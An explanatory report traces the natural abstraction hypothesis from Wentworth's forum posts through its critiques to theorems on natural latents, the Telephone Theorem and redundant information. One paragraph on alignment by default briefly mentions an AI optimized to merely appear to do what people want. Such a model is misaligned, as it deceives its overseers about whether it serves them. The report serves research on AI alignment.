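# The natural abstraction hypothesis, from forum conjecture to natural latent theorems

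## What the hypothesis claims and where it began

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has compact summaries, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that most systems able to learn about the world, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed it in 2020 and 2021 in a series of posts on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He and David Lorell later proved theorems about "natural latents", a mathematical version of these shared concepts.

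The idea is most convincing for a gas in a sealed box. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each takes six numbers, or roughly 10²³ in all. Someone across the room who wants to predict how hard the gas pushes on the walls needs only three numbers: the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. The others don't help her because molecules collide constantly and every collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their angles, so knowing where each one started soon becomes useless. Collisions do conserve the total energy, and temperature is a measure of that energy per molecule. If the hypothesis is right, an alien physicist with different senses would also end up tracking temperature, since there is little else about the gas to track from a distance.

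### From bacteria to "alignment by default"

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and pursued sugar, but model the cell as a dynamical system with no goals or beliefs. He found a similar puzzle in financial markets. He wanted a way to work back from the low-level dynamics of such a system to its model of the world.

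A world-model consists of concepts, so he needed to know which concepts to expect a system to have. He looked mainly to the environment for the answer, telling Filan that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world and that a learner's internal organization is a separate subject. Without this separation, the claim that learners mirror the world's structure would be true by definition.

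The posts on abstraction form a sequence, *Abstraction 2020*, which Wentworth wrote with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its stated aim was a theory of abstraction suited to "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Because such an agent is inside the world, it cannot hold a complete copy of it and has to summarize.

The opening post, *What is Abstraction?*, starts with everyday examples such as a street map of New York, which leaves out potholes, water mains and building facades but still gives correct answers about distances and routes. This suggests a first definition of an abstraction as something that throws information away but can still answer some class of questions. Wentworth noticed that this definition is too broad, because any scrap of information would be an abstraction of anything if one could choose the questions to suit it.

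He fixed this by using distance to determine which questions matter. In most systems, events in one place affect events in another only through a lot of material in between, and noise in that material erases most of the detail. The abstraction is the information that gets through. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat every other star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum, because nothing else about the star's interior makes a difference at that range. One reader objected that a brick wall hides what is behind it because it is opaque, not because it is noisy. That is true, but it doesn't affect the definition, which depends only on what information arrives and not on what stopped the rest.

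Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. Researchers had found networks in which a single neuron, or a simple direction among a few neurons, responded to trees, even though the networks were trained only for predictive power and never taught what a tree was. Wentworth compared them with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the trees but has no compact "tree" variable, and it doesn't need one because it tracks everything. A real network has far too little capacity for that, so to predict anything at a distance it has to pass along a summary, and "tree" is a good summary of a very large number of molecules.

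This is most of the hypothesis. Wentworth (2021) stated it in full on 6 April 2021 in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, which announced a project to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard form.

### Three claims in one

The announcement splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that matters far away.
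- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

The hypothesis's claims of abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility can fail separately. If the world has compact summaries but so many rival ones that no two learners settle on the same set, abstractability holds but convergence doesn't. Artificial systems might also converge on summaries that no human uses. Human-compatibility would then fail, and the convergence would be little help to people who have to supervise those systems.

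Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He thought of convergence as more mathematical, ideally supported by a theorem that any learner of a certain type, in a certain type of environment, ends up with a certain summary. He was not yet sure what such theorems should say, and he expected experiments to help find out. Even with a perfect theorem, someone would still have to show empirically that a human brain or a given neural network is the type of learner it covers.

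Some important parts of the wording are loose. "Far fewer dimensions" has no numerical threshold. For the gas, three numbers work very well, but a fourth describing air currents inside the box would improve predictions slightly, and a fifth would improve them slightly more, so there may be no clear point at which the abstraction is complete. "A wide variety of learners" is worse, because a defender can dismiss any system that fails to share a concept as an exception.

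Wentworth's phrasing also varies in strength. The body of the 2021 announcement equates the low-dimensional summaries with the concepts people typically use. In the abstract, Wentworth claims only that most high-level human concepts are natural, which is easier to believe and harder to refute. The phrase "most human concepts" also appears in Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

### One set of abstractions, or a limited stock

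Commenters on the announcement soon distinguished two readings of the hypothesis. The strong reading is that a given part of the world has one correct set of abstractions, and every capable learner converges on it. The weak reading is that the set of useful abstractions is limited, and which ones a learner uses depends on its needs, senses and tools.

The gas example directly supports the weak reading, because it shows that a small summary exists and works. It doesn't show that no other small summary would work as well. One physicist might describe the gas by its number of molecules, volume and temperature, and another by number, volume and pressure. The ideal gas law converts either description into the other, so they carry the same information. The strong reading therefore has to count two summaries as the same if each can be converted into the other.

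Now suppose the first physicist has only a thermometer, the second has only a pressure gauge, and the volume varies from box to box. Neither can work out the other's measurement from their own. We could keep part of the strong reading by saying that a single full summary exists and each physicist has a piece of it. But then two learners can both have natural concepts and still fail to understand each other.

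Wentworth's position, which he explained in replies to comments, is somewhere between the two. He does not expect all minds to use all the same abstractions, but he expects natural abstractions to be approximately discrete, meaning that none has another arbitrarily close to it. For example, temperature would be a natural abstraction, but temperature multiplied by some odd power of the volume would not. If so, a rough indication is enough to pick out a concept in another mind, provided that mind has the concept.

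If the strong reading is true, an AI's concept of a person is the same as the human concept. If only the weak reading is true, the human concept is probably among the AI's many concepts, but somebody has to find it and check that it is the right one.

### Why alignment researchers cared

*The Pointers Problem*, another of Wentworth's posts, describes the problem that shared concepts were supposed to solve. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness rather than the patterns of light on their retinas, which are all they directly receive. In statistical language, the light is an observable, a variable whose value the agent sees and tries to predict. The tree and the happiness are latents, variables inside the agent's model that explain the observables but that the agent never observes. The post's subtitle states that human values are a function of humans' latent variables.

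Human values are hard to convey to a machine. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves on the news, but higher when the same killings happen and no picture shows them. The AI concludes that she prefers massacres to go unreported. She wanted people to actually be safe, but the AI learned about her estimate of whether they were.

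The difficulty is worse when people care about things that don't exist. If someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy, the AI has nothing in the world to act on. It could adopt the human's model of the world, but it would then inherit the human's mistakes, and its own, better model may not contain the variables the human cares about. Wentworth called this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans.

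The hypothesis offers a possible solution, at least for concepts that refer to something. Building the concept of a person into a machine by hand would mean defining "person" in terms of physics, or supplying enough labelled examples to rule out every near miss. If the machine forms the concept anyway because the concept is a good summary, its designers only have to locate the right internal variable and aim the machine at it. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page by another group of alignment researchers, describes the same plan, which is to take a system whose world-model represents human values accurately enough and build a relatively simple optimizer around it that points to that representation. The group adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence.

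In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth also considered whether the pointing might happen without anyone arranging it. In his scenario, developers first train a network only to predict, and it learns a compact model of human values in the process. They then train a second system on human feedback and give it access to the first. Although feedback is always a flawed proxy for what people want, the second system could score well by using the first network's model of values. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to single out human values, yet noisy enough that the system never finds it can score higher by modelling how the feedback was collected. Wentworth conceded that there may be no level of feedback quality that meets both conditions.

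He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems end up with a simple internal representation of human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance of alignment by this route. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and his own overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. None of these figures are derived from data in the post, so they are best read as a record of how hopeful he was. In a later comment he applied the 70% to a narrower claim, that the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions, and said it was less certain whether the values themselves are.

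Even Wentworth thought alignment by default was unlikely, and most of his doubt was about the step after the hypothesis. Sharing a concept with an AI does not make the AI care about it. The failure he most expected was a system optimized to look as though it were doing what people want, and an excellent concept of what people want would help it look that way. Shared concepts also don't resolve disagreements about facts. One reply to *The Pointers Problem* pointed out that an AI might have someone's values exactly right and still propose plans she has reason to distrust, because the plans depend on beliefs she does not hold.

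### The vocabulary of the theorems

The mathematical work uses five terms from probability and information theory, all of which one toy example can illustrate. A box of gas has a state T, which is either hot or cold with equal probability. Two thermometers at opposite ends of the box give readings X1 and X2, each either "hot" or "cold". Each thermometer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

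- A random variable is a quantity that can take several values, each with some probability. Example: X1 is "hot" with probability 1/2 and "cold" with probability 1/2.
- Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them tells nothing more about the other. Example: the two readings agree 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance, but for someone who already knows T, X1 is no guide to X2.
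- Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Example: T has 1 bit of entropy, and after a look at one thermometer 0.47 bits remain.
- Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Example: one reading carries 0.53 bits about T and 0.32 bits about the other reading.
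- KL divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for making predictions with a distribution Q when the truth follows a distribution P. Its formula is Σ P log₂(P/Q), and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Example: someone who wrongly assumes that the two thermometers are unrelated pays 0.32 bits for each pair of readings.

The figure 0.32 appears twice because the mutual information between two variables is exactly the KL divergence from their true joint distribution to the one they would have if they were independent. When two variables are only nearly independent given a third, the same calculation, conditioned on the third, measures in bits how far they are from conditional independence.

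With these terms, Wentworth's definition of 2020 fits on one line. Let X be the low-level details of a system, Y anything far away, and f(X) a summary computed from X. The summary is an abstraction of X if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

X and Y are conditionally independent given the summary f(X). The summary doesn't have to predict Y well, but it must keep any information X contains about Y. For example, the temperature of a box doesn't help predict the path of one particular molecule in the next room, but neither does a complete list of the box's contents, so the temperature has lost no information about that molecule. Keeping every detail, with f(X) = X, also satisfies the equation, so what matters for abstractability is how small f(X) can be. Wentworth proved that, under this definition, any set of parts in a many-part system that are all far from one another are independent given their summaries.

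### Formalized, tested, restated

This report sorts later work on the hypothesis by whether it formalized, tested or restated a claim. A claim is *formalized* when it has a definition and a proof that other people can check. It is *tested* when somebody makes a measurement that could have contradicted it. It is *restated* when it appears in new vocabulary or with a better example, but without a new proof or measurement. Formalizing a claim does not test it, because a theorem about idealized agents can be correct even if real brains and networks fail to meet its conditions.

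By April 2021, Wentworth had formalized a definition of abstraction and the independence result that follows from it. There was no theorem for convergence, and no agreement on what that theorem should be. The neurons that respond to trees were encouraging evidence but not a test of the hypothesis, because Wentworth used natural abstractions to explain a finding that was already known. He said the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist.

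## Arguments from language, science and the choice of observer

With no direct test available, supporters of the hypothesis argued from familiar facts: children learn words quickly, people translate between distant languages, and concepts from old scientific theories survive in new ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses all three to motivate its main theorem. It also describes a difficulty, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. People who talk and act alike may therefore still think in different concepts, a possibility that any argument from behavior has to rule out.

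### Learning a word from a few examples

Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Spelled out, the argument from this fact runs as follows:

1. A word like "dog" could in principle refer to any of an astronomical number of sets of things.
2. A few examples carry far too little information to choose among that many candidates.
3. Children still end up with roughly the meaning that adults have.
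4. So children must have narrowed the candidates to a short list before they heard the word, and adults must have nearly the same list.

The arithmetic behind the second premise is hard to dispute. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule for "dog" could include or exclude each one. A yes-or-no label removes at most one bit of uncertainty, so learning an arbitrary rule would take about as many labels as there are pictures. Five labels can single out one rule from at most 32 equally likely ones.

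The conclusion follows, but it doesn't explain why the two lists match. The hypothesis attributes the match to the world, but it could also come from what children and adults have in common. They have the same kind of brain, the same senses and similar needs, and by the time a child learns "dog" she already has concepts such as "animal" and "leg", some of which she may have learned from adults. The argument is good evidence that humans share a small stock of candidate concepts. It can't show that a differently built mind would have the same stock, because all the learners it considers are human.

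### Translation between languages

If people from cultures with little common history can translate each other's speech, then their concepts must largely match. That match can't come from a shared culture, though it could still come from shared biology.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) measured how well concepts match across languages by comparing the semantic neighbourhoods (the words closest in meaning to a given word) of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for number, quantity and kinship aligned best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis because its standard examples, trees and dogs, are natural kinds. Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers live near each other or have related histories and cultures, so culture explains some of the match.

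Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied the same question. According to the University of Chicago, they used Wikipedia articles on the same topics in different languages and English essays by people with other first languages. Steimer (2023), in *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*, reports that meanings were similar within a domain but varied across domains, and that concrete meanings such as "hand", "tree" and "pot" varied less. That fits the hypothesis better, although the university's account calls the study strong evidence for relativism in meaning.

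Neither result refutes the hypothesis. Two languages can apply their words for "dog" to exactly the same animals even if the word is close to "pet" in one and to "herding" in the other. A supporter can also say that the hypothesis is about concepts and that words are only a rough guide to them. But this defence weakens the translation argument, which also relies on words as a guide to concepts.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 announcement argued that languages, cultures and even academic fields come up with different abstractions, although all humans have nearly identical brains, and that an AI is unlikely to be as similar to a human as humans are to each other. One answer comes from a reader commenting on a critical post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, who argued that the metre is not a natural abstraction, since different cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia, but that distance,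 which all these units measure, is. This answer defends the weak reading of the hypothesis but gives up the strong one. It would be more convincing with a rule for telling in advance which concepts are like distance and which are like the metre.

### Concepts that outlive their theories

General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but it gives almost the same results when gravity is weak and speeds are low. If Newton's concepts were only a human convenience, their reappearance in a theory with such different foundations would be surprising. According to this argument, they therefore capture something real, which other investigators would also find. Wentworth claims more broadly in his slides that low-dimensional summaries must exist fairly often, or science would not work the way it does.

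This argument has an advantage over the ones about language, because relativity is so far from everyday intuition that inborn habits of thought are a poor explanation for it. But the argument relies on concepts that have survived, and a concept can predict well for decades and still be abandoned. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric and made some correct calculations with it, but modern physics has no such fluid.

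Another, less interesting reason for continuity is that any new theory has to reproduce the old theory's successful predictions, because the old measurements still stand. The concepts can still change. In Newton's theory, a system's mass is exactly the sum of its parts' masses, but in relativity it also depends on the energy of the parts' motion and of the forces between them. The difference is too small to notice at everyday speeds, so "mass" translates well between the theories only at those speeds.

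Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an old concept will certainly carry over to a new theory if the concept meets the conditions of their theorem, the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts. A scientist could therefore check continuity for each concept, rather than treat it as evidence for the hypothesis.

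### Goals, senses and limits

*Abstractions are not Natural* targets the gap in the arguments from language. It argues that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" even if it is exposed to many lectures on Bulgarian history.

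The post's clearest example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole grid, moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. It gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program of unlimited length could hold a separate rule for each pixel, but a short program would sort pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent has the same senses and the same limit on program length, but gets points for a white outer rim and a black central square. It would sort the pixels into rim and centre. The two agents differ only in their goals, but they form different abstractions.

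The example is a weaker objection to the hypothesis than it looks. The pixels start out random, so no part of the grid carries information about any other part, and there is nothing to summarize under Wentworth's 2020 definition. All four concepts come from the scoring rules. One reader made a similar point and added that if both agents played on the same board, the first would need the concepts "rim" and "centre" to predict the second, though this holds only if the first has some reason to predict the second. The game does show that a concept can be useful without being natural, as "top half" is, and it is an open question how many human concepts are like this.

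A defender of the hypothesis replied to each of the post's conditions, and agreed that agents need to live in mostly the same environment. The defender argued that they don't need similar senses, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before their concepts converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Agents also don't need similar goals or limits, as long as these reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire them. Narrower agents will use only some of the natural abstractions, but will choose them from the same discrete set. An agent could avoid abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, so the claim is that reasoning which is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions.

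This keeps Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions are discrete, but narrows the convergence claim from the wide variety of learners it covered in 2021 to highly capable, general ones, with only some overlap expected among the rest. The narrower version still includes the AI systems that alignment researchers worry about most. But the defender also said that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that is part of what "general" means, general agents converge by definition. To keep the claim from being circular, generality would have to be measured in another way, for example by the range of tasks an agent can do.

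Critics have made the same objection about gases, where the hypothesis is strongest. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Soto suggested to Wentworth that pressure is useful only to someone who cares about large-scale behaviour, not to someone who cares where one particular molecule is. Wentworth replied that collisions erase the other details, so even a person tracking one molecule can do no better than pressure, temperature and volume. For some questions, such as the value of a distant decimal place in the molecule's position, those don't help either, and the best summary is empty.

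Soto then pointed out that an observer with different senses starts from different measurements and might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed but argued that capable agents largely overcome this. He compared them to a player who will learn a game's winning condition only near the end, and so does well to collect resources and information useful for many possible conditions. Such an agent learns many abstractions and can pick up new ones when it needs them. Humans are such agents, he said, so they could probably come to understand even an AI's strangest concepts.

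His reply about the single molecule defends the original claim, but his reply about senses weakens it from already having a concept to being able to learn it. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the difference with the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but it took researchers years of study. An engineer looking for a human concept inside an AI needs the AI to have it already. Soto found Wentworth's expectation reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument for it.

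### Who chooses the coarse-graining?

Wentworth continued to use the gas as his main example. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research, he wrote that the gas's short summary is a property of the gas itself, no matter who observes it.

Philosophers of physics have long known a reason to doubt that abstractions are independent of the observer. To derive thermodynamics from the mechanics of molecules, a physicist has to choose a coarse-graining, a division of the possible detailed states into groups that count as the same. Boltzmann's formula for thermodynamic entropy is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of detailed states in a group. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so every group contains infinitely many states. W becomes finite only after the physicist cuts the space of states into small cells and counts those, and classical mechanics doesn't fix the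 size of a cell. Without coarse-graining, the entropy of an isolated gas never rises, so on this view the observer supplies a necessary part of the theory.

Cell size matters little. If every cell is a thousand times smaller, W is a thousand times larger and log W goes up by the same amount for every group. Differences in entropy stay the same, and so does temperature, which depends on how entropy changes with energy.

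The choice of groups matters more. Suppose a box contains two kinds of argon, one at each end, and only one of two physicists has an instrument that can tell the gases apart. As the gases mix, she sees entropy rise, while her colleague sees no change. Both are right about the quantities they can measure. Wentworth conceded this dependence on senses to Soto.

Still, his argument about prediction holds for most observers. An air molecule travels a couple of hundred times its own width between collisions, so each collision magnifies an error in its predicted path roughly a hundredfold. To predict one more collision, an observer needs about two more decimal places of precision, and each molecule collides several billion times a second. An alien with instruments a trillion times better than ours could predict only about six more collisions, or roughly a billionth of a second further ahead. The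 summary of a gas near equilibrium therefore barely depends on how precisely the observer can measure. The argument is harder to extend to everyday concepts, because conservation of energy preserves the summary of a gas, but no conservation law preserves what makes something a tree.

### Laziness and local search

Even if a good abstraction exists, a learner may not find it. Charlie Steiner made this objection in *Take 5*, part of a series of short posts from December 2022. A neural network that has found one solution to a problem gets no higher score for finding another, so its search tends to end there. Which solution it finds first can depend on its random starting point. Training methods that encourage exploration help, but a network that finds a better solution may then forget the old one. Steiner calls this laziness, and thinks humans have it too.

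His objection depends on what "natural" means. Lazy learners will miss many natural abstractions if the word means useful to most agents. But if it means necessary for some task, training will push the agent towards the abstraction, and the agent's score will show whether it has learned it. Steiner suspected that the necessary concepts are basic ones like "discrete object", and that "human values" is not among them.

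Wentworth replied that he meant something between the two, namely abstractions that are "convergent for distributed system produced by local selection pressures". A distributed system has many interacting parts, as a brain or a neural network does. Local selection pressures improve a system through small changes, as evolution and neural network training do. Such a process cannot produce some useful structures, and those would not count as natural.

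This adds a restriction that the original claim lacked. The restriction is sensible, because it covers both brains and neural networks, but it doesn't answer Steiner. Local search produces lazy learners, and two of them may settle on different solutions. If "natural" now means "whatever such systems converge on", convergence is true by definition. Proponents still have to show that human values, or the things people value, are among the concepts these systems converge on.

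Steiner offered three ways forward: build AI that explores more, in a controlled way; look specifically for the concepts that a human-like search would find; or use information about humans during training, so that the AI learns the concepts people want it to. The third option no longer relies on the world alone to determine the concepts.

He also argued in a companion post that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that abstractions are natural to different degrees, depending on how strongly efficient learning algorithms favour them. This answer is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the idea that natural abstractions form a discrete set. If naturalness is a matter of degree, there may be no clear line between the concepts that minds should share and those they might not.

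### What would count against it?

By this point the hypothesis had several versions, and *Abstractions are not Natural* lists the options for saving it:

- Add conditions until no counterexample applies. With enough conditions, this says only that identical systems form identical abstractions, which the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".
- Claim only that some natural abstractions exist. The author then wants to know which ones survive every change of senses, limits and goals.
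- Measure similarity. Alex Altair, a researcher who had discussed the question with the author, suggested that small changes in goals might barely affect an agent's abstractions, and that only exponentially different goals would change them a lot.
- Keep the claim that the world has objective abstractions, but drop the claim that most minds will use them. Bringing convergence back would require a proof that agents can't achieve their goals well without these abstractions.

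Altair's suggestion is the most promising for testing the hypothesis, because it would replace the phrase "a wide variety" with numbers. Altair had not found any work of this kind.

The author had also noticed a pattern in conversations about the hypothesis. People agreed when the author pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, but they then moved on to another part of the idea and did not treat the observation as evidence against it. So the author asked one commenter what strong evidence against the hypothesis would look like.

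The commenter answered that it would count against the hypothesis if different AI systems failed to converge in how they represent reality, at least as described by natural latents or Markov blankets (boundaries that separate a system statistically from its surroundings). But the commenter also said that the hypothesis was true under a restricted set of assumptions, without saying how restricted, and called it a useful frame rather than something to bet one's life on. A failure to converge could then always mean that the assumptions didn't hold. Convergence would also be ambiguous, since AI systems may agree because they share training data.

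The defender who had gone through the post's conditions gave a better answer in the same discussion. One standard way to falsify the hypothesis would be to find systems with general-purpose abilities that failed to converge in the same environment because they had different goals or limits. Finding agents that use a continuum of abstractions, instead of choosing from a discrete set, would also count against it. These predictions are clear in principle, but an experimenter could not use them because nobody in the exchange said how to measure general ability, how closely two concepts must match, or how many mismatches would be too many.

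## The first theorems and the 2023 reviews

Wentworth's plan for testing the hypothesis began with mathematics. To check whether two systems share an abstraction, an experimenter needs a procedure for finding abstractions, and computing them from the 2020 definition is infeasible. Suppose a program has to work out what information one end of a wooden chair gives about the other. If it divides each end into 50 patches with 10 possible states each, a full table of probabilities for one end alone would have 10⁵⁰ rows. In 2021 and 2022, Wentworth looked for theorems that would narrow the form an abstraction can take, so that a program would have far less to search.

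Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan were the first outsiders to write out full proofs of his main results, in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review published in March 2023. Nate Soares, who had worked on the same question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a separate review twelve days later.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message M0 and the later versions M1, M2 and so on form a Markov chain, because each player hears only the previous player's version. In a physical example, M0 is the temperature of a toaster and the later messages are successive layers of air around it.

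The argument has four steps:

1. No player can add information about M0 that the previous player lacked. The mutual information between M0 and Mn therefore stays the same or falls at every step.
2. Mutual information is never negative, so it has to level off at some limit, which may be zero.
3. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing. The exact loss from Mn to Mn+1 is I(M0; Mn | Mn+1), the number of bits that Mn still adds about M0 for someone who already knows Mn+1.
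4. If the loss is zero, both messages justify the same beliefs about the original: P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | Mn+1).

Wentworth calls the equality in the last step a deterministic constraint, because anyone could compute the same quantity from either message. The length of the message would be such a quantity if every player got it right. Lang states in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* that, for variables with finitely many values, a step loses no information exactly when the beliefs match in this way.

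For example, the original message might be two fair coin tosses, A and B. Each player copies A perfectly but flips B with probability 0.1.

| Steps | Bits that survive about A | Chance that B is still right | Bits that survive about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

After 20 steps, someone who hears the message knows A for certain but can do little better than guess B. Their beliefs about the original message depend almost entirely on A, the only quantity that every link passes on exactly.

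For the box of gas, the messages are snapshots of the molecules at successive times, and the constraints are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth concluded that over a long enough chain, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

One of his own examples shows that this conclusion needs care. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, with a typical error of 1 mm each, and throws the first piece away. She then does the same with each copy, and so on. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, so no step preserves anything exactly. But the average length hardly changes from one generation to the next, because the errors largely cancel. The tenth generation has 1,024 strings, and their average still gives the original length with a typical error of about 1 mm. The information survives through a constraint that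 becomes exact only in the limit. An appendix to the review *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* warns that the probability of an exact match can be zero at every step, and that people who know the theorem only from summaries are likely to miss this.

A commenter on the post gave what they called an "uncharitable summary" of the theorem. They said that to predict M0 from Mn, it is enough to keep the probabilities that Mn implies for M0, which is true by definition, and that these probabilities eventually settle down because information can't keep being lost forever. The commenter thought Wentworth wanted to replace the probabilities with something like pressure, volume or an average, and saw no general method for finding such quantities. They also pointed out that the theorem deals with a single fixed M0, so it doesn't show that one summary of a nearby object is enough to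 predict everything far away, which is what a shared concept would have to do.

This summary describes the mathematics fairly. The theorem turns the search for long-distance information into a search for conserved quantities. Wentworth valued this because solving equations is much easier than adding up probabilities over 10⁵⁰ states. The theorem does not guarantee that the conserved quantities are few or that a person would recognize them.

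### Small summaries and exponential families

Even if an abstraction is a short list of numbers, the probabilities of the details given those numbers could be very complicated. Wentworth hoped to rule this out by extending the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics.

The theorem is about sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that keep all the information the data contain about an unknown parameter. Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, gives the example of a possibly biased coin, for which the number of flips and the number of heads are as informative as the full record. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* explains that the sample mean and variance are enough for samples from a bell curve, however many measurements there are.

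Most distributions don't allow this. For independent samples from one distribution, a summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* gives the form as

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi) ) · Π h(Xi).

Here Θ is the unknown parameter and the Xi are the data points. The function g turns each data point into a short list of numbers, and the summary is the sum of those lists. The function f sets how strongly the summary counts for or against each value of Θ, h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sum is the number of heads, and f is log(p/(1−p)).

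A small summary requires this form because the probabilities of independent data points multiply, so their logarithms add. Each data point contributes a curve giving the logarithm of its probability at each value of Θ. If a few numbers always determine the shape of the total, however many points there are, then all the curves must be weighted sums of a few basic ones. The summary gives the total weight on each basic curve.

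By contrast, data points from a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, contribute curves that can't all be built from a short list of basic curves. An exact summary therefore has to keep every data point, even though the centre of the distribution is a single number.

Wentworth's generalization drops the requirement that the data points be independent. It covers large systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, as in most physical systems. If a small summary exists, most of the distribution has the exponential form, with a limited number of exceptions. Exceptions are possible because one number in a summary of, say, five could record a single variable in full, and that variable could then affect the answer in any way. According to *The Additive Summary Equation*, which contains the underlying algebra, the exceptions are a very small fraction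 when there are far more variables than numbers in the summary.

If abstractions always led to exponential families, a program could store a few functions and coefficients instead of an enormous table. Wentworth told a commenter that he hoped to show this in general for information at a distance in large, complex systems.

The classical theorem has limits that matter for this hope. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that Wentworth had left out the condition that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. For example, if a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest value seen is a sufficient statistic, but the distribution is not an exponential family. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, another forum post, states the theorem with this condition. The theorem also applies only to exact summaries. The median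 of a large Cauchy sample keeps about 81% of the information about the centre, which would be good enough for most purposes. Everyday concepts are approximate too, so they could be excellent summaries of a world that is not made of exponential families. Cook reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a kind of paradox in the theorem, since exponential families are a narrow class and modern statistics works with much richer ones.

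### Abstractions as redundant information

The summary in the Telephone Theorem depends on how someone divides the world into layers. In 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that needs no layers, in which an abstraction is information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. His example is a spinning gear. Someone could work out how fast the whole gear turns from any small patch of it, but not the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch. Jenner and colleagues call this the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which says that natural abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information.

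To find the redundant information in a set of variables X1, X2, …, XN, Wentworth used a procedure called resampling:

1. Draw a value for every variable from their joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random, erase its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat the second step many times.

The information about the original values that remains in the final values is redundant, and its amount is the mutual information between the two sets. Suppose five patches of an object each record one shared bit A and one private bit, for 6 distinct bits in total. The procedure erases each patch in turn and restores A from the other four, but it replaces the private bit with a new coin toss. After it has done this to every patch, A is the only one of the 6 original bits that remains.

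Statisticians use nearly the same procedure, Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that is never lost.

The definition works less well when the copies are imperfect. The thermometers from the first section are each right 90% of the time. With two thermometers, a new reading for one, drawn based on the other's reading, matches that reading only 82% of the time, so repeated redrawing soon erases the original readings. By this definition the redundant information is zero, although both thermometers measure the same thing.

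With 100 thermometers the process takes an extremely long time, because to switch from mostly "hot" to mostly "cold" one at a time, the readings have to pass through an even split, which has a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴. But the trace still disappears eventually, so noisy copies like these have redundant information above zero only if there are infinitely many of them.

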